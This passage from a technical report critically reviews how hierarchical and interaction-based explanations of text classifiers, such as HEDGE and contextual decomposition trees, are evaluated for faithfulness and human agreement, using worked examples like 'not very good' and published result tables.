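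The same restriction affects a word that interacts with two distant phrases. In the invented sentence "a thriller without suspense and, despite all the noise, surprises", the word "without" reverses both "suspense" and "surprises". A tree that joins "without" to "suspense" can add "surprises" only at a higher node. The score at that node may show a strong interaction between the two groups, but it cannot show that "surprises" interacts with "without" and not with "suspense", so a reader might conclude that the model combines "suspense" and "surprises".

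A binary tree can also show structure that the model doesn't have. In the model that outputs 1 when at least two of three words are present, all three pairs interact equally, so an algorithm has to choose arbitrarily which pair to merge first. The tree then groups two words apart from the third, although the model treats all three the same. A node with three branches would represent this correctly, but the algorithms that merge two groups at a time never create one.

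Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested their trees on 2,048 logical functions they had built, whose correct groups were known. Each function combined 11 inputs through nested ANDs and ORs. The trees contained 96.8% of the true groups, but the F1 score was only 45.1% because they also contained many groups that were not in the functions. Some extra groups are unavoidable, because if one AND combines four inputs, a binary tree has to add two smaller groups that are not in the function.

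A graph avoids the restriction, since a word can link to every word it interacts with. Lu and colleagues present their directional scores this way. In the thriller example, "without" would have one link to "suspense" and another to "surprises". But a graph of word pairs has no node for a phrase such as "very good", so it can't show a prediction building up from smaller units to larger ones. It also soon becomes as hard to read as the list of pairs that the tree was meant to replace, since 20 words have 190 possible links.

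## Tests of faithfulness to the model

The algorithms in the previous section build three different trees for "not very good" from the same eight outputs. A test of faithfulness should help choose between them by comparing each tree with what the model computes. Nobody can write down that computation for a real classifier, so most tests are indirect. They change the text in a way that should affect the prediction if the explanation is correct, then measure how much the prediction changes.

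### AOPC and log-odds

The usual test removes the words with the highest scores. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average fall in the probability of the predicted class:

$$\text{AOPC}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[p(\hat{y}_i \mid x_i) - p\bigl(\hat{y}_i \mid \tilde{x}_i^{(k)}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the number of texts, $\hat{y}_i$ is the class the model predicts for text $x_i$, and $\tilde{x}_i^{(k)}$ is $x_i$ without the $k$% of its words that score highest. Higher values are better.

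Papers on trees usually report this fall at one or two values of $k$, often 20, so the number is a point on a curve rather than an area. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, use the fuller version, which removes all $n$ words of a text one at a time and averages the fall over the steps:

$$\text{AOPC}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl[f(x) - f(x \text{ without its top } j \text{ words})\bigr]$$

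Suppose again that the invented model outputs the probability of "favourable" minus the probability of "unfavourable". An output of −0.4 then means that the model predicts "unfavourable" with probability 0.70.

| Words removed | none | not | very | good | not, very | not, good | very, good | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "unfavourable" | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

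Leave-one-out and the Shapley value both rank "not" as the strongest support for "unfavourable", and removing it lowers the probability by 0.65. Leave-one-out ranks "good" second, because "good" supports the prediction in the full review, and with both words removed the total fall is only 0.20. The Shapley value ranks "very" second, and with "not" and "very" removed the total fall is 0.50. Removing every word gives a fall of 0.20 in both cases, so the average fall is 0.35 for leave-one-out and 0.45 for the Shapley value. Leave-one-out has the lower average because it scores "good" in the full review, which contains "not", but the test removes "good" after "not".

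The result reverses if the test removes the lowest-scored words first. Edin and colleagues call this version sufficiency, and in it a smaller fall is better. The fall is 0.083 for leave-one-out and 0.133 for the Shapley value. The two halves of the standard test therefore order the two rankings' faithfulness in opposite ways, even with three words and complete knowledge of the model.

The log-odds score replaces the top $r$% of words with padding and averages the logarithm of the change:

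$$\text{Log-odds}(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{p\bigl(\hat{y}_i \mid \tilde{x}_i^{(r)}\bigr)}{p(\hat{y}_i \mid x_i)}$$

A lower log-odds score is better. Removing "not" gives a score of log(0.05/0.70) = −2.64. The name "log-odds" is misleading because the formula uses a ratio of probabilities, not odds. The score depends on relative changes in probability, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 scores −0.12 and a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 scores −0.69, although the two count equally in AOPC.

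### HEDGE's results come from the bottom row

*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* tested HEDGE on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and on longer film reviews from IMDB. It used three classifiers and removed 20% of the words. These are some of the AOPC scores:

| | SST, LSTM | SST, CNN | SST, BERT | IMDB, LSTM | IMDB, CNN | IMDB, BERT |
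|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.441 | 0.434 | 0.464 | 0.630 | 0.598 | 0.335 |
| LIME | 0.444 | 0.473 | 0.134 | 0.764 | 0.691 | 0.060 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.450 | 0.487 | 0.462 | 0.757 | 0.707 | 0.355 |
| HEDGE | 0.458 | 0.494 | 0.479 | 0.783 | 0.719 | 0.411 |

HEDGE came first in every column of the table. Most of its leads over the next-best method are small, between 0.007 and 0.019, and the table gives no margins of error. The largest lead, 0.056, is for BERT on IMDB. Leave-one-out did better than HEDGE when the test removed only a few words. HEDGE also had the best log-odds scores, such as −0.862 for BERT on SST, compared with −0.723 for leave-one-out.

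None of these numbers depends on the tree. To compare HEDGE with word-level methods, the paper ranked the words in the bottom row of each tree by their node scores. A single word's node score is the model's margin for that word alone, which is the same wherever the algorithm cuts the text. An algorithm that cut the text at random would therefore have produced the same numbers as HEDGE. For example, all three trees for "not very good" have leaves with margins of 0.2, 0 and −0.6, so they all get an AOPC of 0.45.

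The paper describes AOPC and log-odds as tests of its scoring function, and the results are useful evidence for that function. An earlier section described a classifier deliberately trained to misread isolated words, for which phrase-alone scores were badly wrong. The AOPC and log-odds results suggest that ordinary sentiment classifiers treat isolated words sensibly enough for ranking them. The results provide no evidence about where HEDGE cuts the text or how it scores longer phrases.

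### Testing the groups

Ju and colleagues let the groups affect the result. In their published 2023 version, the test sorts all the groups in the tree, including single words, by score. It removes whole groups in that order until it has removed the required number of words, skipping any group with more words than are left to remove. In their 2022 preprint, they divided each group's score equally among its words. If a group was too large, they chose individual words from it by the words' own scores.

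They explained BERT on SST and on MNLI, the sentence-pair task from the buffet example. They ran each test twice, once deleting the words and once replacing them with padding. The table shows the AOPC after removing 20% of the words, and the average AOPC over all eight combinations of dataset, removal method and percentage (10% or 20%).

| | SST, deletion | SST, padding | MNLI, deletion | MNLI, padding | Average of eight |
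|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.420 | 0.433 | 0.682 | 0.658 | 0.525 |
| LIME | 0.558 | 0.566 | 0.789 | 0.793 | 0.625 |
| Agglomerative contextual decomposition | 0.390 | 0.383 | 0.611 | 0.614 | 0.479 |
| HEDGE | 0.441 | 0.467 | 0.709 | 0.709 | 0.547 |
| Ju and colleagues, leave-one-out tree | 0.563 | 0.590 | 0.768 | 0.785 | 0.636 |
| Ju and colleagues, LIME tree | 0.619 | 0.624 | 0.873 | 0.866 | 0.685 |

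Groups help most when words are redundant. In the earlier model, "bad" and "awful" each nearly saturate the output, so removing either one lowers the support for the predicted class by only 0.005. If the input also contains "slow", which contributes a fixed 0.1 to that class, a test that follows a plain leave-one-out ranking removes "slow" first and then one of the other two, for a total fall of 0.105. A tree that has merged "bad" and "awful" gives the pair a score of 1.0, and removing both words lowers the support by that amount.

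However, a tree could improve the result by luck. It adds $n-1$ groups to the $n$ single words, and the test can choose whichever score highest. In the last example, merging two of the three words at random would pair "bad" with "awful" a third of the time. A higher AOPC than a flat list's therefore doesn't show that the algorithm chose its groups well.

The most informative experiment in the paper uses two control trees. One merges groups at random, and the other merges only neighbours, choosing the pair with the strongest interaction. Random merging was slightly better than plain leave-one-out on SST and almost no better on MNLI. Ju and colleagues suggest that random groups are more likely to contain a meaningful combination when the text is short. Merging neighbours by interaction beat both random merging and leave-one-out, and merging by interaction without the adjacency rule was better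 still on both datasets.

All the trees in this experiment use leave-one-out scores, the same model and the same way of removing words. Any advantage the test gives to deletion-based scores therefore applies to every tree, and the differences between trees must come from the groups. This is the best evidence so far that second-order scores produce better groups than chance, and that the adjacency rule makes the groups worse.

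The AOPC test applies only to small groups of words. A fifth of a 20-word sentence is four words, so the test skips every group of five or more. A tree could be completely wrong about how its large phrases combine and still get the same AOPC. The test also selects groups that strongly support the prediction, so it seldom uses groups in which one word cancels another, though readers often want to find these.

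The comparison for the LIME tree is less reliable. LIME scores from different levels of the tree are not comparable, so Ju and colleagues tested each level separately and reported the best one. To compensate, they reported the best of ten runs for plain LIME. Ten runs of one method probably differ less than ten levels of a tree, so choosing the best result still favored the tree. Plain LIME's average also rose from 0.562 in the preprint to 0.625 in the published version, a change about as large as the tree's final lead of 0.060.

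### Results for the faster methods

Chen and colleagues report much larger gains for *PE*. With 20% of the words deleted from film-review sentences in the Rotten Tomatoes dataset, *PE* had an AOPC of 0.352, compared with 0.195 for the LIME tree of Ju and colleagues, 0.134 for HEDGE and 0.117 for the leave-one-out tree. *PE* also had the highest AOPC on TREC, a set of questions sorted into six types (0.220, against 0.106 for the next-best method), and on Yelp reviews (0.138 against 0.084).

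Like HEDGE's results, these test the word scores, not the tree. The scores come from a separate formula, which takes a word's leave-one-out effect and subtracts the word's hyperbolic distances to the point for the predicted class and to the centre. When Chen and colleagues dropped each part of the formula in turn on TREC, the leave-one-out part mattered most. Their tables have no row for plain leave-one-out, so it is unclear how much the hyperbolic distances add.

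The rival methods also scored surprisingly low. The leave-one-out tree scored 0.117 here but 0.563 in the experiments of Ju and colleagues, which also used BERT and film-review sentences. The two studies used separately trained models and may have averaged the falls differently. But *PE*'s score of 0.352 is lower than the 0.420 that Ju and colleagues found for plain leave-one-out, so *PE*'s lead may come partly from how the rival methods were set up.

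Nie and colleagues claim less for HETSG, describing its explanations only as competitive. They also introduced a new metric for the comparison.

### How the choice of mask can decide the winner

If a test deletes only one word, the fall in probability is that word's leave-one-out score. In the invented review, deleting "not" lowers the probability by 0.65, which is half of the word's earlier score of −1.3 with the sign reversed, because a probability changes half as fast as the difference between two probabilities. So no method can beat leave-one-out on this single-word test, which explains why leave-one-out did so well against HEDGE when few words were removed.

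*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared leave-one-out, HEDGE and Marg using BERT on SST. Marg replaces a word with likely alternatives chosen by BERT and averages the predictions.

| Test | Leave-one-out | HEDGE | Marg |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, deleting top words (higher is better) | 0.541 | 0.466 | 0.477 |
| AOPC, replacing top words with BERT's suggestions (higher is better) | 0.378 | 0.324 | 0.391 |
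| AOPC variant, padding the unimportant words (higher is better) | 0.935 | 0.978 | 0.928 |

Each method scores best on the test whose mask most resembles its own. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using such tests to compare attribution methods, which goes further than the results require. The tests still measure how a model reacts to losing certain words, and a lead that holds under several kinds of mask is better evidence than a lead under one. In later work on trees, some of the same researchers continue to use these tests, reporting results for both deletion and padding, but acknowledge that AOPC still tends to favour methods based on erasing words.

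Three papers have now compared leave-one-out with HEDGE by deleting 20% of the words from SST sentences and explaining a BERT model:

| | Model's accuracy | Leave-one-out | HEDGE | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The HEDGE paper | 92.4% | 0.464 | 0.479 | 0.134 |
| *Logic Traps* | 86.4% | 0.541 | 0.466 | not tested |
| Ju and colleagues, 2023 | 91.7% | 0.420 | 0.441 | 0.558 |

HEDGE is slightly ahead in two of the papers and far behind in the third. LIME has the lowest score in one and the highest in another. The HEDGE paper takes LIME's low score as a sign that LIME cannot fully interpret BERT, but LIME's score of 0.558 in another paper shows that this is not true in general. Differences in training and implementation can evidently affect scores more than the choice of method does, so a lead of one or two hundredths in a single paper is weak evidence that one method is better.

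Masked text is also unnatural, which affects the test as much as the scores. A sentence missing a fifth of its words is often ungrammatical, and the probability may fall for that reason alone. A baseline that deletes words at random would show how much of each AOPC comes from damage to the sentence, but the main AOPC tables for HEDGE, the trees of Ju and colleagues, and *PE* don't include one. Training the model on masked text, the remedy from Hase and colleagues described in an earlier section, would help here too, although the test would then apply to the retrained model.

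### Why AOPC cannot compare models

In the HEDGE table, IMDB reviews give an AOPC of 0.783 for the LSTM and 0.411 for BERT. It would be natural to conclude that HEDGE explains the LSTM better, but Edin and colleagues show that the range of possible scores depends on the model. They compare two functions of four inputs, all switched on:

$$f_{\text{or}} = 0.7\,(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \lor x_4), \qquad f_{\text{and}} = 0.7\,(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \land x_4)$$

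The AND and OR functions differ only in how their inputs interact. With AND, removing $x_1$ immediately lowers the output by 0.7. With OR, either input is enough, so the output doesn't change until both $x_1$ and $x_2$ are removed. The best order of removal gives an average fall of 0.925 for AND and 0.6 for OR. The worst order gives 0.65 for AND, so the least faithful ranking for AND scores higher than the most faithful one for OR.

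Real classifiers differ in the same way. On one dataset, the highest possible AOPC averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences and journals that had compared AOPC scores across models. Their solution is to rescale each text's score by its own limits:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

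For "not very good", the six possible orders give averages from 0.083 to 0.45. Rescaling this range to run from 0 to 1 changes leave-one-out's score from 0.35 to 0.73 and the Shapley value's from 0.45 to 1. The printed formula has the maximum in place of the minimum in the numerator, but the algorithm uses the minimum.

Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of the words, which is feasible for about a dozen words at most. For longer texts, a beam search builds the orders one word at a time and keeps only the best few at each step. Rescaling can change which method comes first over a whole dataset, because a text with a narrow range then counts as much as one with a wide range, but it can't change which comes first on a single text. The published AOPC scores for trees are not normalised.

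### Shuffling the words of a phrase

The HEDGE paper introduced a test for phrases, called the cohesion score. It takes the most important span in the tree, removes its words from the text and puts them back one by one at random positions. If the words depend on each other, scattering them should lower the probability of the predicted class. The score averages this fall over $Q = 100$ shuffled versions of each text, $\bar{x}_i^{(q)}$:

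$$\text{Cohesion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\Bigl[p(\hat{y}_i \mid x_i) - p\bigl(\hat{y}_i \mid \bar{x}_i^{(q)}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

For the LSTM, HEDGE scored 0.020 on SST and 0.050 on IMDB, and agglomerative contextual decomposition scored 0.015 and 0.038. These scores depend on the tree, unlike the AOPC results. But the differences are only 0.5 and 1.2 percentage points of probability, and they come from one type of classifier.

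One problem with the score as a measure of interaction is that shuffling breaks the grammar of the whole sentence, because the displaced words also separate words outside the phrase. Shuffling a longer phrase does more damage, and the paper notes that both methods can select very long phrases. It mentions no limit on length when describing the score. Shuffling random spans of the same length would have shown how much of the fall was due to the choice of phrase.

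Second, words can interact even when their order doesn't matter. A model that ignores word order could still give the outputs in the table for "not very good". It would make the same prediction for every shuffled version, so every phrase would have a cohesion score of zero, even though "not" reverses "good". HEDGE's phrases scored 0.124 for BERT on SST, about six times their score for the LSTM. The paper concludes that BERT relies more on context, but BERT may simply be more sensitive to scrambled sentences.

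### Deleting and inserting pairs

A more direct way to test second-order scores would be to rank the pairs of words by score and remove the top pairs first. Baniecki and colleagues suggest such tests for the metagame. A deletion curve starts with the full text and removes pairs, while an insertion curve starts with an empty text and adds them.

The invented review shows a difficulty with both the deletion and insertion tests. Deleting "not" and "very" lowers the probability of "unfavourable" by 0.50, while deleting "not" and "good" lowers it by only 0.20. The deletion curve would favour a method that ranked "not" with "very" first, although nearly every formula in this report gives "not" and "good" a much stronger interaction. Insertion favours "not" with "good", because adding that pair to an empty text raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.75, while adding "not" and "very" raises it only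 to 0.60.

Like the pair weights in *PE*, both curves measure the total effect of a pair, not its interaction. Subtracting each word's separate effect would fix this but would leave the second difference, so the interaction score most similar to the second difference would again do best on the test.

### Models that follow known rules

A test can avoid this circularity if the correct answer is known in advance. This is true of Janizek and colleagues' simulated data and Zhang and colleagues' logical functions, described earlier, but neither involves sequences that resemble language. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules.

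This test uses small networks trained to tell valid strings from strings with one altered symbol until they made no mistakes on the training or test data. Such a network has presumably learned the rule, so the symbols that the rule connects should have the strongest interactions. In the first language, a string is valid if its first two symbols are the same. In the second, Dyck-2, strings consist of round and square brackets, and a string is valid if every bracket closes correctly.

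The measure is the average relative rank. For each symbol $i$, the test ranks its interactions with all the others from 0 for the weakest upwards, and checks the rank $R_i(j)$ of the correct partner $j$:

$$\text{ARR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{I}}\frac{R_i(j)}{n-1}$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of correct pairs and $n$ the length of the string. A perfect method scores 1, and random scores give about 0.5. The table shows results for an LSTM.

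| | First language, zero baseline | First language, best baseline | Brackets, zero baseline | Brackets, other bracket type as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

The choice of baseline affects the results more than the choice of formula. With zero embeddings, even the two Shapley indices are barely better than chance on brackets. They are almost perfect when the baseline swaps each bracket for one of the other type, such as "[" for "(". To see why, suppose the model outputs 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. Changing one bracket's type makes a valid string invalid, but changing both brackets of a matching pair keeps it valid. With the other brackets unchanged, the second difference is therefore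 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 for a matching pair and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for any other pair.

Ordinary words have no such counterpart. A more general method fills the gaps with symbols sampled to fit the rest of the string, and with it both Shapley indices scored 0.99 on brackets. Doing the same for natural text requires a language model. That approach did poorly in tests by Hase and colleagues, although they measured something different, the accuracy a classifier loses on masked text.

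Archipelago and integrated Hessians were each perfect on the first language with a suitable baseline. Archipelago needed baselines sampled from invalid strings, and integrated Hessians needed valid ones. Jumelet and Zuidema's conclusion that both methods consistently fail to find the correct interactions is therefore true for brackets but not for the first language. The plain input Hessian, which has no baseline, scored 0.93 on the first language and 0.41 on brackets, so a method's success on one artificial task is a poor guide to its success on the next.

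Faithfulness is even harder to test on natural language. Jumelet and Zuidema also explained a RoBERTa model trained to judge whether English sentences are acceptable, and checked whether each word interacted most strongly with its parent in a grammatical parse. Zero embeddings, which did poorly on brackets, were among the best baselines here, scoring 0.746 with the Shapley interaction index. The highest score, 0.757, came from masking both words together with padding as the baseline, a method that doesn't measure interaction. Nobody knows whether RoBERTa uses these grammatical links, so a low score could mean that the method is bad or that the model works differently. Jumelet and Zuidema call the gap between controlled tests and real models the attribution generalisation problem.

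The faithfulness tests covered only pairs of symbols, not trees. Brackets would be a good test for trees, because a nested string already has a correct hierarchy. However, the adjacency rule would be a handicap, because the outer brackets in "([])" belong together but aren't adjacent. A tree of unbroken spans can join them only after including the inner pair.

A newer controlled test uses data that contain no rule. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and ModernBERT on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, and the models performed at chance level. If neither the model nor the attribution method had a bias, the top-scored token should be equally likely to be at any position. Instead, six first-order methods all consistently favoured some positions or tokens over others across ten training runs. With ModernBERT on sequences of full stops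 and commas, for example, plain gradients strongly favoured the first position, while integrated gradients was more balanced across positions but favoured full stops over commas.

Some of these preferences may come from the models, which can react to position even when it is useless. But the methods disagreed about the same trained models, so Kamp and colleagues conclude that at least some of the bias comes from the methods. Interaction scores built from first-order scores, such as those of Ju and colleagues and the metagame, could have the same bias. The same experiment would be easy to run on trees. If an algorithm regularly grouped the first few tokens of random sequences, we should be suspicious of similar groups in real sentences.

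### Stability under small changes

It seems reasonable to expect similar inputs to have similar trees. Singh and colleagues tested this for agglomerative contextual decomposition, but on images of handwritten digits rather than text. They used five kinds of adversarial attack, which make tiny changes to an image to change the model's prediction. They ranked the pixels by when each one joined the tree, and compared the rankings before and after each attack.

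The correlations, each averaged over 100 predictions, ranged from 0.59 to 0.76. The same tree-building algorithm produced correlations of only 0.13 to 0.26 when it used scores from masking pixels. The stability therefore comes mainly from contextual decomposition, not from the rule that only neighbouring pixels can join.

Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that the trees capture fundamental features of an image and ignore noise. But the attacks are designed to change the prediction, so something in the model's computation must have changed too. A tree that stays nearly the same may be missing the change a reader would most want explained.

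The opposite mistake is to blame the explanation for a change in the model. *Logic Traps* demonstrates this with a two-part classifier in which the first part selects some of the words and the second part sees only those, so the selection shows directly which information the prediction used. Ju and colleagues replaced up to 10% of the words in SST sentences with synonyms, searching for versions that kept the prediction but changed the selection as much as possible. For 31.8% of the sentences, they found a version in which the old and new selections had no words in common. This rose to 50.5% when they replaced up to 20% of the words.

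These are worst cases, since the search looked for them, but they show that a model can reach the same answer from different words in two nearly identical sentences. When it does, a faithful tree should change too. A cleaner test of stability would keep the text and model fixed and repeat only the random sampling that many methods use, because any difference between the trees would then come from the method.

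## Tests against human judgement

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank contains a parse tree for each film-review sentence and a human sentiment rating for every phrase in the tree. Researchers can therefore compare an explanation with human judgements at every level of the tree, not only for individual words. Jin and colleagues trained their classifiers on the sentences without the phrase ratings, scored every phrase in the parse trees, and calculated the correlation between the scores and the ratings.

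One parse of "not very good" joins "not" to "very good". In a hypothetical set of ratings for this parse, people rate "not" at −0.2, "very" at 0.1, "good" at 0.5, "very good" at 0.8 and the whole review at −0.5. The invented model's outputs for each phrase alone have a correlation of 0.99 with these ratings. The correlation is 0.85 for sums of Shapley values, even though they contain no information about interactions. It is only 0.44 for the effects of masking each phrase in the review, partly because the effect of "very good" is negative, which is correct when "not" comes before it.

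The table gives the results of Jin and colleagues for the treebank, along with those of a word-level test explained below.

| Correlation | Phrases, BERT | Phrases, LSTM | Words, BERT | Words, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling and occlusion | 0.663 | 0.565 | 0.627 | 0.723 |
| Sampling and contextual decomposition | 0.602 | 0.566 | 0.548 | 0.715 |
| Gradient-based Shapley method | 0.599 | 0.540 | 0.507 | 0.702 |
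| Phrase alone | 0.489 | 0.559 | 0.201 | 0.680 |
| Averages over training texts | 0.474 | 0.496 | 0.522 | 0.727 |
| Masking the phrase | 0.408 | 0.490 | 0.223 | 0.649 |
| Agglomerative contextual decomposition | 0.370 | 0.186 | 0.305 | 0.250 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.307 | 0.473 | 0.233 | 0.623 |

Sampling and occlusion clearly does best on BERT. On the LSTM, running the model on the phrase alone does almost as well as the best method, with a small fraction of the computation. The gradient-based Shapley method only adds up word scores, yet it matches sampling and contextual decomposition on BERT. A high correlation with human judgements therefore doesn't show that a method has found any interactions.

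The test also favours the kind of score that Jin and colleagues set out to build. The treebank's raters judged each phrase on its own, so a phrase has the same rating in every sentence. A score that describes a phrase's effect in a particular sentence will often differ from that rating, even if it describes the model accurately.

The low figures for agglomerative contextual decomposition on the LSTM are hard to explain. Singh and colleagues reported that their changes to the original rules made little difference on small sentiment models, but in these tests the correlation for the changed rules is less than half that for the original ones. Either the changes matter more than Singh and colleagues thought, or the two groups implemented them differently.

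### Interaction scores as labels

Tsang and colleagues ran the phrase test on BERT using only the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores. The correlation was 0.794 for sampling and occlusion and 0.836 for Tsang and colleagues' own phrase score, which is the output with everything except the phrase replaced by underscores, minus the output for underscores alone. This score is similar to the "phrase alone" score, which did much worse in the experiment of Jin and colleagues. Using only extreme scores probably explains part of the difference, since the correlation for masking the phrase also rose, from 0.408 to 0.639. It also means that each method was tested on a different set of phrases, although Tsang and colleagues report similar results for other percentages.

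Interaction scores for pairs of words correlated poorly with human judgement, at −0.018 for the Shapley interaction index, 0.128 for integrated Hessians and 0.286 for Shapley-Taylor. Tsang and colleagues conclude that attributions from the last two are uninterpretable. Interaction scores are unsuitable as node labels, as the earlier example of "bad" and "awful" showed, but these results are not evidence against using them to decide which words to join.

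### Word scores and a linear model

The word-level test uses a linear model instead of human raters. Jin and colleagues trained this model, which ignores word order and gives every word a fixed coefficient, then correlated the coefficients with the word scores from each explanation. They reasoned that if the linear model is accurate, its coefficients show how important each word generally is.

A word such as "good" has the same coefficient in every review, so this test also favours scores that ignore context. To measure this effect, Jin and colleagues averaged each word's scores over the test set before calculating the correlation. On BERT, the correlation rose from 0.233 to 0.364 for contextual decomposition and from 0.223 to 0.295 for masking, while the correlation for sampling and occlusion stayed at 0.63. Variation between contexts therefore explains some of the gap between the methods,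 but not most of it.

A simple average over training texts did best on the LSTM, and on Yelp reviews it did best for both models. This is unsurprising, because the linear model learns its coefficients from the same texts. The test can identify methods that produce mostly noise, but comparing with a bag of words can't show whether a network combines words correctly.

### Choosing the better of two models

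Singh and colleagues asked eleven graduate students who had taken a machine learning class to use explanations to judge which of two models was more accurate. One was a normal LSTM with 85.8% accuracy on film reviews. The other was the same network with a quarter of its weights shuffled, which reduced its accuracy to 79.8%. Each question showed how both models handled two sentences. Each model was right about a different one, so students couldn't choose by counting correct answers.

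On film reviews, students did better than chance only with agglomerative contextual decomposition, the tree method, and with plain contextual decomposition, which has no tree. The tree method did significantly better than integrated gradients and masking but not significantly better than plain contextual decomposition, so most of the benefit could have come from the scores rather than the tree. With 33 answers per method, three from each student, the study could have missed a moderate benefit from the tree. On photographs, only the tree method beat chance, but its leads over the other methods were not significant (p-values from 0.07 to 0.15).

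The design is good because an explanation that made the damaged model look sensible would lead students to the wrong answer. Unfortunately, later work on trees copied the other half of the study.

### Ranking explanations by trust

In the other half, the students ranked four explanations of the same prediction by how much each made them trust the model. The tree ranked first on film reviews and photographs, significantly ahead of all three alternatives.

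All the predictions in the study were correct, and the survey described the model to the students as the good one. An explanation method that makes every model look trustworthy would do well under these conditions. To show that the trees help people trust the right predictions, the study also needed to include wrong predictions, which people should trust less.

Jin and colleagues used the same ranking task. For BERT on film reviews, people ranked sampling and occlusion significantly above agglomerative contextual decomposition (p < 0.05) and the gradient-based Shapley method (p < 0.001). All four explanations used the treebank's parse tree, so they differed only in the scores on the nodes. For an LSTM that identified relations such as "sibling" between people in a text, people ranked sampling and contextual decomposition well above the original contextual decomposition and the phrase-alone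 score (p < 10⁻⁶).

### Guessing the prediction

*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* tested HEDGE with nine crowdworkers, who guessed an LSTM's predictions for 100 IMDB reviews. They could answer "negative" or "positive", or "N/A" if they couldn't tell. The score is the share of guesses that matched the model's predictions.

| Method | Share of matching guesses |
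|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.89 |
| LIME | 0.85 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.82 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.78 |
| Agglomerative contextual decomposition | 0.68 |

The workers saw each review with its single highest-scoring word or phrase, but not the tree. The researchers limited phrases to five words because the top ones could be very long. The study therefore tests whether HEDGE can find a telling phrase. HEDGE's lead over LIME is about four reviews in a hundred, and the paper reports no significance test.

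The workers could also guess the model's prediction from the review itself. The LSTM classified 87% of the reviews correctly, so someone who ignored the explanation and judged every review correctly would have matched the model 87% of the time. HEDGE's 0.89 is barely above that. The highlighted phrase can also reveal the prediction. If a method is given the model's prediction of "negative" and highlights "terrible", the worker will guess correctly whether or not the model used that word.

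HEDGE's score fell to 0.84 for a convolutional network and 0.75 for BERT, the most accurate of the three models. The paper suggests a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but it's also possible that five words are too few to explain a model that uses more of the context. Workers would have matched BERT about 97% of the time by reading the reviews and ignoring the explanations, so the highlighted phrases seem to have made their guesses worse.

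### When plausibility and faithfulness diverge

The hate-speech study by Ballestero Ribó measured plausibility and faithfulness on the same predictions. Up to three annotators had marked the words that made a social media post hateful. A BERT model classified 90.3% of the test posts correctly as hateful or normal. The first column below shows how well each method's word scores separate marked words from unmarked ones (1 is perfect). The other two show how far the model's confidence falls when the highest-scoring words are removed, and how well the model keeps its confidence when given only those words. Higher is better in every column.

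| Method | Agreement with annotators | Removing top words | Keeping top words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated directional gradients | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Shapley values | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Integrated directional gradients ranked first for plausibility, or agreement with the annotators, but last for faithfulness to the model. The two measures didn't always conflict, since Shapley values beat integrated gradients in every column.

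The method's six-point lead in plausibility over integrated gradients must come from its rescaling and its treatment of signs, unless the implementations differed in other ways. Interactions can't explain the lead because they don't enter the score for a single word. By the formula given earlier, that score is the size of the word's integrated-gradients score divided by the distance between the word's embedding and the baseline, then rescaled.

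Some of the differences between the faithfulness figures in the table may come from how concentrated each method's scores are. The test removes every word whose share of the total score exceeds a threshold, and averages the fall in confidence over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Suppose that in the invented review one method gives "not" 90% of the total and another gives it 50%. The test removes "not" at thresholds up to 0.9 for the first method, but only up to 0.5 for the second, so the first gets a better result even if both rank the words identically.

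Ballestero Ribó also tested the trees level by level and obtained 0.13 for removing the top phrases and 0.72 for keeping them. These figures are higher than the method's word-level ones, but phrases contain more words, so removing them does more damage. The thesis uses weights to adjust for this, but it has no rival tree for comparison. Ballestero Ribó couldn't measure the trees' plausibility because nobody had annotated whole trees by hand.

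One example in the thesis confuses how a person would read a word with how the model used it. In a post containing an ethnic slur, the method scored "cutie" as evidence of hate, and the thesis calls this incorrect. A person would be wrong to read the word that way, but the model may have used it as evidence of hate, in which case the score is correct.

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) found a similar conflict for interactions in a larger comparison, *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*. They compared scores for single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases, using BERT and BART, another transformer, on two tasks that relate one text to another. They formed the phrase pairs by clustering the word-pair scores and gave each type of explanation the same number of words.

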